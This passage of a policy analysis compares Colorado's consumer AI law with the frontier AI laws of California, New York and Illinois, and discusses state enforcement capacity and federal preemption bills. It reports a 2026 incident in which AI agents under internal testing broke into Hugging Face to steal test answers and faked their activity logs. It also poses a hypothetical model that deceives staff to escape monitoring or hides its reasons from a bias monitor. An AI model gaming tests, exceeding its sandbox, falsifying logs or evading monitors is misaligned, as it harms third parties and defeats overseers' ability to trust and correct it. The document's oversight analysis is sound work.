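Whistleblower protection did not come from Colorado either, because SB 24-205 had none. California's version extends existing labor law, which already banned retaliation against employees who report illegal conduct and gave them a state hotline. SB 53 adds protection for staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. These employees can sue, so enforcement in California is not left entirely to the attorney general.

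Otherwise, none of the four laws lets private plaintiffs sue. SB 24-205 and RAISE explicitly rule out private suits, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) finds no private right to sue in SB 315. This is the strongest functional similarity between the two kinds of law, but political pressure explains it better than copying does. Businesses generally fight hard against private suits, and Bauer-Kahan dropped the private right to sue from her California discrimination bill before Colorado's bill existed.

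### Where the frontier devices came from

The evidence best supports companies' own safety policies as the source of the frontier framework. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, seven months before Colorado's bill. SB 53's findings state that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, and RAISE repeats the sentence with small changes. No similar statement by drafters supports a Colorado origin.

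Voluntary commitments helped spread the use of safety frameworks. In May 2024, the month Polis signed SB 24-205, leading AI companies agreed to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies have signed. CSIS compared nine frontier AI governance frameworks, including these commitments, state bills and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine called for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. SB 1047 called its version a "safety and security protocol", and the Assembly committee describes SB 53's framework as a recast version of that protocol.

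CSIS concludes that the lighter frontier bills that became law mirrored industry practice. This fits California and New York well, though the conclusion rests on only a few bills. Illinois is a harder case because developers were not already undergoing yearly compliance audits routinely. The conclusion also helps explain why Colorado's law struggled. Large AI developers had written safety frameworks before any state required them, but few landlords or clinics routinely assessed their software for discrimination.

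Research on discrimination may also have influenced the frontier laws. SB 53 lets developers publish their transparency reports as part of a "system card or model card", a document that describes what a model is for and how it performs. AI ethics researchers proposed model cards in 2018, partly to show how a system's accuracy differs between demographic groups, and companies then adopted the format for other purposes. Colorado's law also mentions model cards, as one way for developers to inform deployers. But the format reached California's law through industry practice, so California could have adopted it even if Colorado had never legislated.

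### What does not carry over

Discrimination often shows up in statistics. Suppose a hiring tool passes 100 of 500 men (20%) and 60 of 500 women (12%). If the tool were equally likely to pass anyone, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. The gap gives the employer a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the applicants' qualifications might differ. After changing the tool, the employer can measure the gap again.

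The same method works badly for catastrophes. If there were a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten years without one. By the usual statistical standard, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above roughly one in four. Even that calculation assumes the risk stays constant, although developers release new models every few months.

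Developers instead test what a model can do. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The result suggests chatbots could lower one barrier to building a weapon, but it doesn't show how many people would try or succeed, or how much a safeguard would reduce the danger. The committee also notes that bias has already had real-world effects, while experts still debate the risk of losing control of AI.

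This difference weakens the case for copying Colorado's duty of care into a frontier law. A court could compare an employer's results with those of similar employers and ask whether a cheap fix would have helped. It would have much less evidence for deciding whether a developer's safeguards against a biological attack were reasonable. Legislators therefore have a reason, apart from lobbying, to regulate procedures and disclosure instead.

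The contrast has limits. Measuring discrimination requires data on race or sex that many employers do not collect for every applicant, and a firm that hires five people a year makes too few decisions to analyze. And some industries do estimate the risk of rare disasters. Nuclear regulators, for example, count how often pumps and valves fail and combine those rates. The closest equivalent for AI would be records of near misses, such as thefts of model weights that nobody has yet misused. But the frontier laws mostly require reports only after someone has been hurt, so regulators will receive little of this information.

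### One company under all four laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model as a chatbot and also sells employers a product that uses it to rank job applicants. To see how the laws fit together, imagine that SB 24-205 had taken effect as written and that the year is 2028, when Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's framework and audit duties begin. The developer would owe these documents:

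| Document | Required by | Goes to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the hiring product, including tests for discrimination | Colorado | Employers that buy it | When they get the product |
| Summary of how the company manages discrimination risk | Colorado | Public website | Updated within 90 days of a major change |
| Notice of discrimination | Colorado | Attorney general and known customers | Within 90 days |
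| Frontier AI framework | California, New York, Illinois | Public website | Reviewed yearly; major changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Public website | With each new or substantially changed model |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California, New York, Illinois | Each state's designated office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
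| Critical safety incident report | California, New York, Illinois | Each state's designated office, plus Illinois's attorney general | 15 days in California; 72 hours in the others |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | Each state's designated office | Renewed every two years in New York |
| Audit report | Illinois | Public website, the state agency and the attorney general | Yearly |

The disclosure statement is a registration form. New York's asks for the company's addresses, major owners and three contacts.

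In Colorado, employers that buy the product would themselves have to write a risk-management policy, complete the yearly impact assessment, notify applicants and explain rejections. They would file nothing under the frontier laws, because a company that only uses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in its account of RAISE. If a startup had built the hiring product on the developer's model, it would have to produce the documentation Colorado requires but none under the frontier laws.

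The developer could use one model card to describe the model's intended uses and limitations both to Colorado's employers and in its frontier transparency report. The risk assessments would have little in common, since a test for unequal pass rates does not measure the risk from biological weapons. The developer could probably use a single framework for all three frontier states, because their laws cover the same ten topics.

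If the developer's tests show on March 1 that the product has probably been discriminating unlawfully against women, the developer has until May 30 to tell its customers and Colorado's attorney general. It has nothing to report under the frontier laws. If it instead discovers at 9 a.m. that day that the model has been deceiving staff to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, it must tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on March 4 and California by March 16. Colorado's discrimination law requires no report in that case.

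One fault could conceivably trigger both kinds of report. If the model had learned to hide from the developer's bias monitor its reasons for rejecting women, the discrimination would be reportable in Colorado. The deception would be reportable in the other states only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might reasonably argue that deceiving a hiring monitor doesn't show this, and none of the three frontier laws specifies how much evidence would be enough.

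## Whether enforcement built for consumer laws can serve frontier oversight

A frontier developer's incident report is useful only if someone in state government can judge it and act on it. Supporters of consumer AI laws hope the offices that enforce them will also learn to do this. So far, the ability to investigate and sue carries over best to frontier oversight, but it comes mostly from decades-old general consumer protection statutes and very little from the new AI laws.

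### Which offices do the work

Attorneys general enforce both kinds of law. Most of the other duties fall to separate agencies:

| State | Consumer AI rules | Frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general; privacy agency (automated decisions); civil rights agency (hiring) | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Department of Technology advises on updates; attorney general sues |
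| New York | Attorney general; New York City's consumer and worker protection department (hiring audits) | Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules; attorney general sues |
| Illinois | Attorney general; human rights agency (hiring) | Emergency-management agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general sues |
| Colorado | Attorney general writes rules and sues | No frontier law |

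The best public figures on cost are forecasts that California legislators saw before they voted on SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) estimated the Office of Emergency Services' costs in the low millions of dollars a year, plus one-time spending on a system to receive reports. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year. The state Justice Department, which the attorney general runs, would need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired staff to bring cases, perhaps enough for one or two lawyers. By comparison, the 2020 ballot measure that created California's privacy agency guarantees it at least $10 million a year.

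Enforcement is constrained by recruiting as well as money. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, asked how California could recruit people to oversee such complex technology on state salaries and with a $60 billion deficit. A little evidence now comes from *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 that lists its contributors' later jobs. Michael Chen, who worked on it at Oxford, is now at the Office of Emergency Services. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group on frontier models, has gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI. The list is far too short to measure a labor market, but it suggests that the state has to outbid AI companies for staff.

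### Five parts of enforcement capacity

"Capacity" covers several abilities, and practice with consumer cases helps with some of them much more than others.

| Ability | Does consumer enforcement build it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and suing | Yes | Lawyers still need technical help |
| Working relations with developers | Partly | Much of the contact comes from other kinds of law |
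| Writing rules | Yes | The offices with practice mostly lack power over frontier models |
| Technical evaluation | A little | Testing a hiring tool is very different from testing a frontier model |
| Protecting sensitive information | A little | Frontier reports may reveal security weaknesses |

#### Investigating and suing

The Hugging Face hack shows why legal powers matter. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

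OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only 18 days of activity. It had detected irregularities more than a month before that period began. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

An attorney general does not have to accept such terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Lawyers in consumer fraud cases routinely draft subpoenas, dispute claims of privilege and work out from internal messages what managers knew. Bonta's lawyers probably understand the models less well than METR's researchers did, but they can demand the records that OpenAI kept out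 of the METR investigation.

#### Writing rules

Consumer laws give some state offices practice at writing detailed AI rules. Colorado's attorney general is writing such rules now, and California's privacy agency has finished rules on automated decisions. Neither office has any authority over frontier models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general use regulations to adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead.

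New York is in a better position because its Department of Financial Services can write rules under RAISE. But the department learned to write technical rules by supervising banks and insurers, so little of that experience came from consumer AI laws.

#### Technical evaluation

Consumer cases sometimes require officials to check a technical claim. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general's investigators concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. A state could use similar skills to check a frontier developer's published test results.

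Investigating a loss of control is harder. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face hack, including how quickly OpenAI noticed the breach, how hard the test environment was to escape, and whether the instructions and incentives had pushed the models toward cheating. A consumer litigator could probably answer the first question from emails, but the other two require people who have built such tests.

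Even a basic description of the event can go wrong. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. But the hack happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved had never been public. This may only be loose wording, but a lawyer who made the same mistake in a complaint would allege the wrong failure. States can hire outside experts, as they do in pollution and drug cases, but someone in the office still has to choose them and understand their advice.

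#### Protecting sensitive information

California sends frontier reports to its Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That choice makes sense because large developers must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which might describe abilities or weaknesses unknown outside the company. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

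The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned before the law passed that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. They were arguing for fewer reports, but the worry is reasonable. Attorneys general handle trade secrets and victims' records in consumer cases, but a foreign intelligence service has much less reason to steal those than an account of how a new model finds software flaws.

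#### Working relations with developers

Bonta's office was already familiar with OpenAI before the hack because it had helped oversee the company's restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, says Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI whose security commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

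Attorney General Rob Bonta's agreement with OpenAI gives California leverage over the company that SB 53 does not give it over other developers. But Bonta obtained the agreement through his authority over charities, which applied because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. He could not have used that authority to get the same commitments from Google or Meta.

### New York City's hiring audits

Consumer enforcement has a poor record when officials have to find violations themselves. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

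For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13. The 373 employers without audit reports were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Some employers may also have had an audit done and withheld a bad result.

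The city has more power than student investigators, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was barely using that power. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city's 311 help line also sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place.

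The small number of complaints isn't surprising, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. Waiting for complaints would work even worse for catastrophic risk, since there may be no victim until a disaster happens. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports from developers.

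New York City's failure is a stronger warning about careless frontier audits than about missing ones. The city would have had to check thousands of employers, many of which could plausibly say the law did not apply to them. A frontier law covers a few well-known companies, so officials in Illinois will easily notice if a developer publishes no audit. Careless audits will be much harder to spot, and the comptroller's findings suggest that an office can miss problems even in documents it has already looked at.

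### The state suits against OpenAI

Attorneys general have done better when the harm is visible and the defendant is obvious. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14 ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

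California then sued OpenAI over the hack itself. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported on November 16 that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the company's lack of safeguards. The suit concerns loss of control of a frontier model, while his office's experience with technology companies is largely in consumer protection.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so a claim under it would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework or misled people about it. California's much broader unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices generally, and doesn't require the state to prove any catastrophic risk. If a court accepted that an inadequately secured test was an unfair practice, the state could use an ordinary consumer law against conduct that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

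Either route could still fail. OpenAI could argue that an internal test is not a business practice aimed at consumers, and that Hugging Face, the direct victim, can sue for itself. The suits show that states are willing to sue a leading developer, but they are too recent to show whether states can win.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its reporting rule did not cover the most serious incident of the year, the Hugging Face hack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Because nobody had died or been injured, it could have qualified only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk.

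Arnold and Llerena think the deception was arguable and the higher catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show, since the hack did limited financial damage. But they were writing in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had told legislators that the hack did not count, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

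Officials may need the details of an incident to decide whether it was reportable, but developers have to provide those details only if it was. Even then, the report could be as short as a date and a summary. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have investigative powers and developers to report loss of control even when it hurts nobody.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and none of the incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. As the title suggests, OpenAI now favors a stronger law. Bauer-Kahan, whose Assembly committee held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

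California has not yet published the number of incident reports it has received. According to the National Law Review, the state must publish its first anonymized summary of incidents by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must begin publishing summaries of whistleblower reports then too. A total of zero incident reports would be hard to interpret because it could mean that there were no qualifying incidents, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to report.

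#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of an SB 53 violation came from outside government. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

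This dispute is close to ordinary consumer enforcement. A company made a public promise, and a lawyer has to decide what the promise meant and whether the company kept it. An attorney general's office could handle most of that without expertise in machine learning, and would need technical help only to judge how independently the model could work.

#### xAI's minimal framework

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that xAI's framework describes its safety practices in cursory and general terms, but thinks this is enough to comply with SB 53 and that California has no realistic way to demand more. A developer that promises little can't easily break its promises, so enforcing SB 53 strictly could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

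California has been able to demand more from xAI under laws on present harms. In January 2026, Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent, including images of children. That same week he ordered the company to stop creating and distributing such material, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The laws he relied on prohibit the images themselves, so the state did not have to identify a promise that xAI had broken.

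This gap comes from what the two laws require, so better lawyers would not close it. New York might narrow it after RAISE takes effect in 2027 if the state's financial regulator uses its rulemaking power to require more detailed frameworks. Bullock doubts, for both practical and constitutional reasons, that a New York agency could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could. xAI would be an obvious company to test this on because it has already sued two states over disclosure rules.

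### The case for federal capacity

Bullock wants the federal government to start building expertise in regulating AI now, partly because AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, governments will need to regulate it in complex ways, and an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. The federal government has far more money and relevant experience than any state, and only it can realistically run high-stakes national security projects.

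Illinois's audits are the main example. SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it gives no agency explicit authority to define these requirements. Future of Privacy Forum also points out that Illinois has no system for licensing auditors. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The main deterrent would be the risk that a careless auditor is later sued. Bullock considers the audit provisions well designed but expects them to fail because the state lacks the capacity to run such a program for companies based elsewhere.

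New York City's experience supports this. The city also relied on auditors that companies paid, and it did little to check compliance. But the prediction about Illinois is untested, because no audits are due until 2028.

Arnold and Llerena, who also work at the Institute for Law & AI, add that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security threats, and that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about developers' internal use of AI. A report about a dangerous ability might therefore sit in a state office that can't act on it. Ball and Rozenshtein had asked in 2024 how state legislators could weigh the security tradeoffs without access to classified intelligence.

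These arguments are stronger on what the federal government could do than on what it has done. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock describes this as a scramble in which the government used powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. Bullock also concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would probably run a federal program, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

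### The case for states

States have acted while Congress has not, and attorneys general are already investigating the companies that the frontier laws cover. Pennsylvania has no frontier law, but its attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI about the hack. The office filed the announcement under "Fraud Protection & Consumer Alerts".

States are no longer quite alone in acting, however. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to escalate its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers when Bonta served the subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The commission also does consumer protection work, so if enforcement skills carry over from consumer cases to frontier ones, the federal government has them too.

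California is trying to build some of the capacity that Bullock says states lack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations released on November 18 call for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state should also be able to order a dangerous model shut down immediately and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

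These powers would solve the xAI problem, since a developer could no longer choose its own standard. They would also require much more of the state than SB 53 does. To order a shutdown, officials might have to decide within hours whether a model was dangerous, possibly against the advice of the people who built it. An office with a budget in the low millions and a few technical staff would find this very difficult. The four outside experts who advised on the recommendations have backgrounds mostly in technology policy, law and ethics, so they could help design the system but would not be making the emergency decisions.

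Another possible compromise is for state lawyers to enforce federal rules. TechFreedom, a think tank that wants Congress to stop states from applying their own consumer laws to AI, would still let attorneys general enforce federal consumer law against AI companies. It notes that Congress already lets them enforce federal laws on children's privacy and spam. States would keep their investigators and courtroom experience even if they lost their own statutes, and a federal agency could handle the technical standards. But states would lose the freedom to act when that agency did nothing, which is much of the reason for involving them.

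### Do consumer and frontier cases compete for staff?

In California, consumer and frontier enforcement probably compete for staff mainly within the attorney general's office. The Office of Emergency Services does not handle complaints about hiring software or chatbots, so a surge in those complaints would not delay its review of incident reports. The risk of delay is greater in Illinois, because its attorney general both receives frontier reports and enforces consumer law.

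Bonta has been building a unit to oversee AI while handling both kinds of case. Hu and Dastin (2026), in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, reported in February that the office was continuing to investigate xAI and was concerned about chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or told them how to kill themselves. Legislators were considering a bill to require the office to set up a program to build AI expertise. In the same interview, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time". Present harms evidently gave these offices a reason to hire, and the same people could later work on frontier cases.

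The consumer work does not seem to have delayed the case over the hack. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company said its models were responsible. By comparison, a group of states including California sued Meta, Instagram's owner, almost two years after announcing an investigation of Instagram in 2021. The cases differ a lot, since OpenAI had admitted the basic facts and the hack was urgent news.

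The less visible but necessary work of checking whether developers keep the promises in their frameworks might be suffering instead. In February, a nonprofit did this for GPT-5.3-Codex. Time sheets from Bonta's office would show whether anyone there does it routinely, or whether lawyers put it aside whenever a case about children comes in. An elected attorney general would have reasons to put those cases first, because they have identifiable victims and attract more public attention.

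### What has moved from consumer to frontier work

The California attorney general's office has moved from present-harm cases to a frontier case, bringing its subpoena power and experience with technology companies. The multistate coalition also carries over from consumer enforcement, where attorneys general have long formed such groups. There is no public record of particular lawyers or engineers moving from one kind of AI case to the other. Chen, the one technical hire whose career path is public, came from a university.

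Deception seems the legal theory most likely to carry over from consumer cases to frontier oversight. The eight states say OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A ruling on how specific a safety claim must be before a company is liable for it would help in both kinds of case. If the states obtain documents on how OpenAI decides a model is safe to release, those might also be useful, though courts often restrict how states can use documents from a lawsuit.

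None of this depended on a consumer AI law. Bonta could have served the same subpoena without Colorado's law on hiring software or California's law on chatbots, because the power to investigate businesses is much older than either. The enforcement record is therefore a much stronger reason to protect generally applicable consumer law from preemption than to pass more AI-specific consumer laws as preparation for frontier oversight.

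Frontier cases may also be changing what consumer enforcers want from legislators. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks.

AB 1405, a new California law, could become the first example of a tool that serves both consumer enforcement and frontier oversight. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the state's failed discrimination bills, also wrote this one. The registry covers people who check AI systems and models for compliance with state law, so it could include both a statistician who tests hiring software and a security firm that examines a frontier developer. A second new law, SB 813, sets up a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI models.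 Audits of hiring tools are more numerous and easier to check than frontier audits, so California could learn to catch careless auditors by reviewing them, then apply the same methods to frontier audits. Illinois might also use California's list of approved auditors before its own audits begin in 2028.

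## The 2026 federal bills that would replace state frontier laws and spare consumer laws

State enforcement of frontier laws would matter much less if Congress took over. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have replaced the three state frontier laws with federal rules, while letting states keep most of their laws on chatbots, hiring software and other uses of AI. They narrowed the preemption in July. By early December Trahan had revised the bill again so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

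| | Great American AI Act, draft of June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Revised FRONTIER Act, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate the development of any AI model | Impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Fall below the federal rules |
| What states could still do | Apply general laws and common-law remedies; regulate deployment and use | Apply general laws; regulate deployers and users; protect minors; control their own purchase and use of AI | Keep or adopt stronger laws |
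| How long preemption would last | Three years | No end date | No ceiling on state law |
| What Congress offered | Published frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | The same, plus minimum standards for frameworks and emergency orders against dangerous models | A federal regulator, evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |

None of these versions has become law, but the June and July versions are still some evidence against the claim that consumer laws cause the preemption of frontier laws, because they targeted frontier laws and mostly left consumer laws alone.

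### The June draft

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed the draft when it came out (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock described it as a true compromise that everyone dislikes.

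According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft based its federal duties on SB 53. It kept California's $500 million revenue threshold, its requirement to publish frameworks and its 15-day deadline for incident reports. Large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a federal license, to check whether they followed their frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would run the system with up to $100 million a year.

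The draft improved on SB 53 in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that developers would have to report incidents even if they caused no actual harm, although the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer. Bullock found two other gaps. The whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, so it would not have covered someone who reported a serious but legal danger. It was also unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

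In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". That ban would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan's office described California's training-data law (AB 2013) and part of a law on labeling AI content as preempted, but the three frontier laws as "federalized". The bill made no such distinction, and states would have had to stop enforcing all of them. Developers would have owed federal duties in place of SB 53's, but the draft's nearest substitute for AB 2013 was a pilot program for a documentation template.

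Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put the country behind China. The draft would have done little about that patchwork, because most of the variation comes from consumer laws, which it would have left in place, while the three frontier laws were already very similar. The number of consumer laws still made her argument sound better, which supports the claim that such laws hinder frontier governance. But Houchin might well have backed the bill without that argument.

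### Development and deployment

Under *The Great American AI Act* (2026), in the text published by Trahan's office, whether a state law survived depended on whether it regulated a model's development or its deployment. Development meant what a developer does with a model before making it available, including setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to release. Deployment meant making the model available to use, copy or combine with other software. States could regulate anything from that point on, including products built on the model.

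Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to score rental applicants and sells it to landlords. A state could still have required the landlords to notify applicants, but it could not have required the company to test the model for bias before release, because that testing is part of development. A state law that forbids landlords to use a model unless its maker tested it for bias is harder to classify. It formally regulates use, but it would work only by changing what the company does during development.

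Bullock thinks courts would probably look at how a law works, so a state could not escape preemption through clever wording. He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from regulating slaughterhouse operations preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. On this reading, the June draft would also have preempted a law about deployment if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. Bullock concedes that there is no firm precedent, since no earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considers the phrase narrower than "relating to", which appears in some other statutes, but broader than the federal spam law's "expressly regulates".

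*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that Bullock kept leaving out the word "model". The draft defined a model as the numerical weights that training produces, excluding software built around them. The essay argues that only a few companies train cutting-edge models, while people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year, and probably millions. State laws usually use "developer" to mean someone who builds an AI system. On this narrower reading, most of what states call development would have counted as deployment under the draft, and most state laws would have survived.

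The word "model" narrows the draft less than the essay suggests. The draft covered models of every size, and it made anyone who fine-tunes an existing model the developer of the new version. The tenant-screening company would therefore have been a model developer, even though its product is far from the frontier, while a competitor that built its product on someone else's unmodified model would not have been one.

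#### Three state laws under the two readings

Under both readings, the draft could have preempted SB 53, which regulates how developers assess a model's risks and decide whether to release it. The draft's definition of development included both activities. DLA Piper's *US Federal* also concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. California might have tried to keep its incident-reporting rule for models already in public use, since the draft preserved laws about activities after deployment, but that rule is a small part of SB 53.

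Bullock and the essay disagree most about Colorado's SB 26-189, the law on automated decisions that replaced SB 24-205. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" have preempted it. The essay's response is that the law covers developers of decision tools, most of whom do not develop models, so the draft would have preempted at most a few of its duties. The essay has the better argument. A rejected applicant's rights to a notice, an explanation and a human review all concern a tool already in use. The duty closest to development requires the tool's maker to describe its categories of training data, which it can do without training anything differently. The law would therefore have passed most of Bullock's own functional test.

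Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires chatbot operators to make disclosures, respond to users with suicidal thoughts and protect minors. Bullock lists it among the laws that the draft might or might not have preempted, because operators might need to retrain a model to comply. The essay replies that operators could instead use output filters, standing instructions to the model, parental controls and human review, and that many don't train their own models. The law also says that it does not make a model's developer liable for violations by someone else's chatbot service. This makes the law hard to describe as a regulation of model development, although a court might still have considered whether filters worked well enough in practice.

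Some consumer laws were more exposed to preemption than Idaho's. According to the startup group Engine, Tennessee's new felony covers knowingly training AI to provide emotional support. A court could have found that this regulates model development under either reading. Texas prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock thought the draft would preempt that rule too, but the essay notes that Texas's attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system nobody has deployed.

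### The July bill

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong essay, describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of the 269-page June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors still presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

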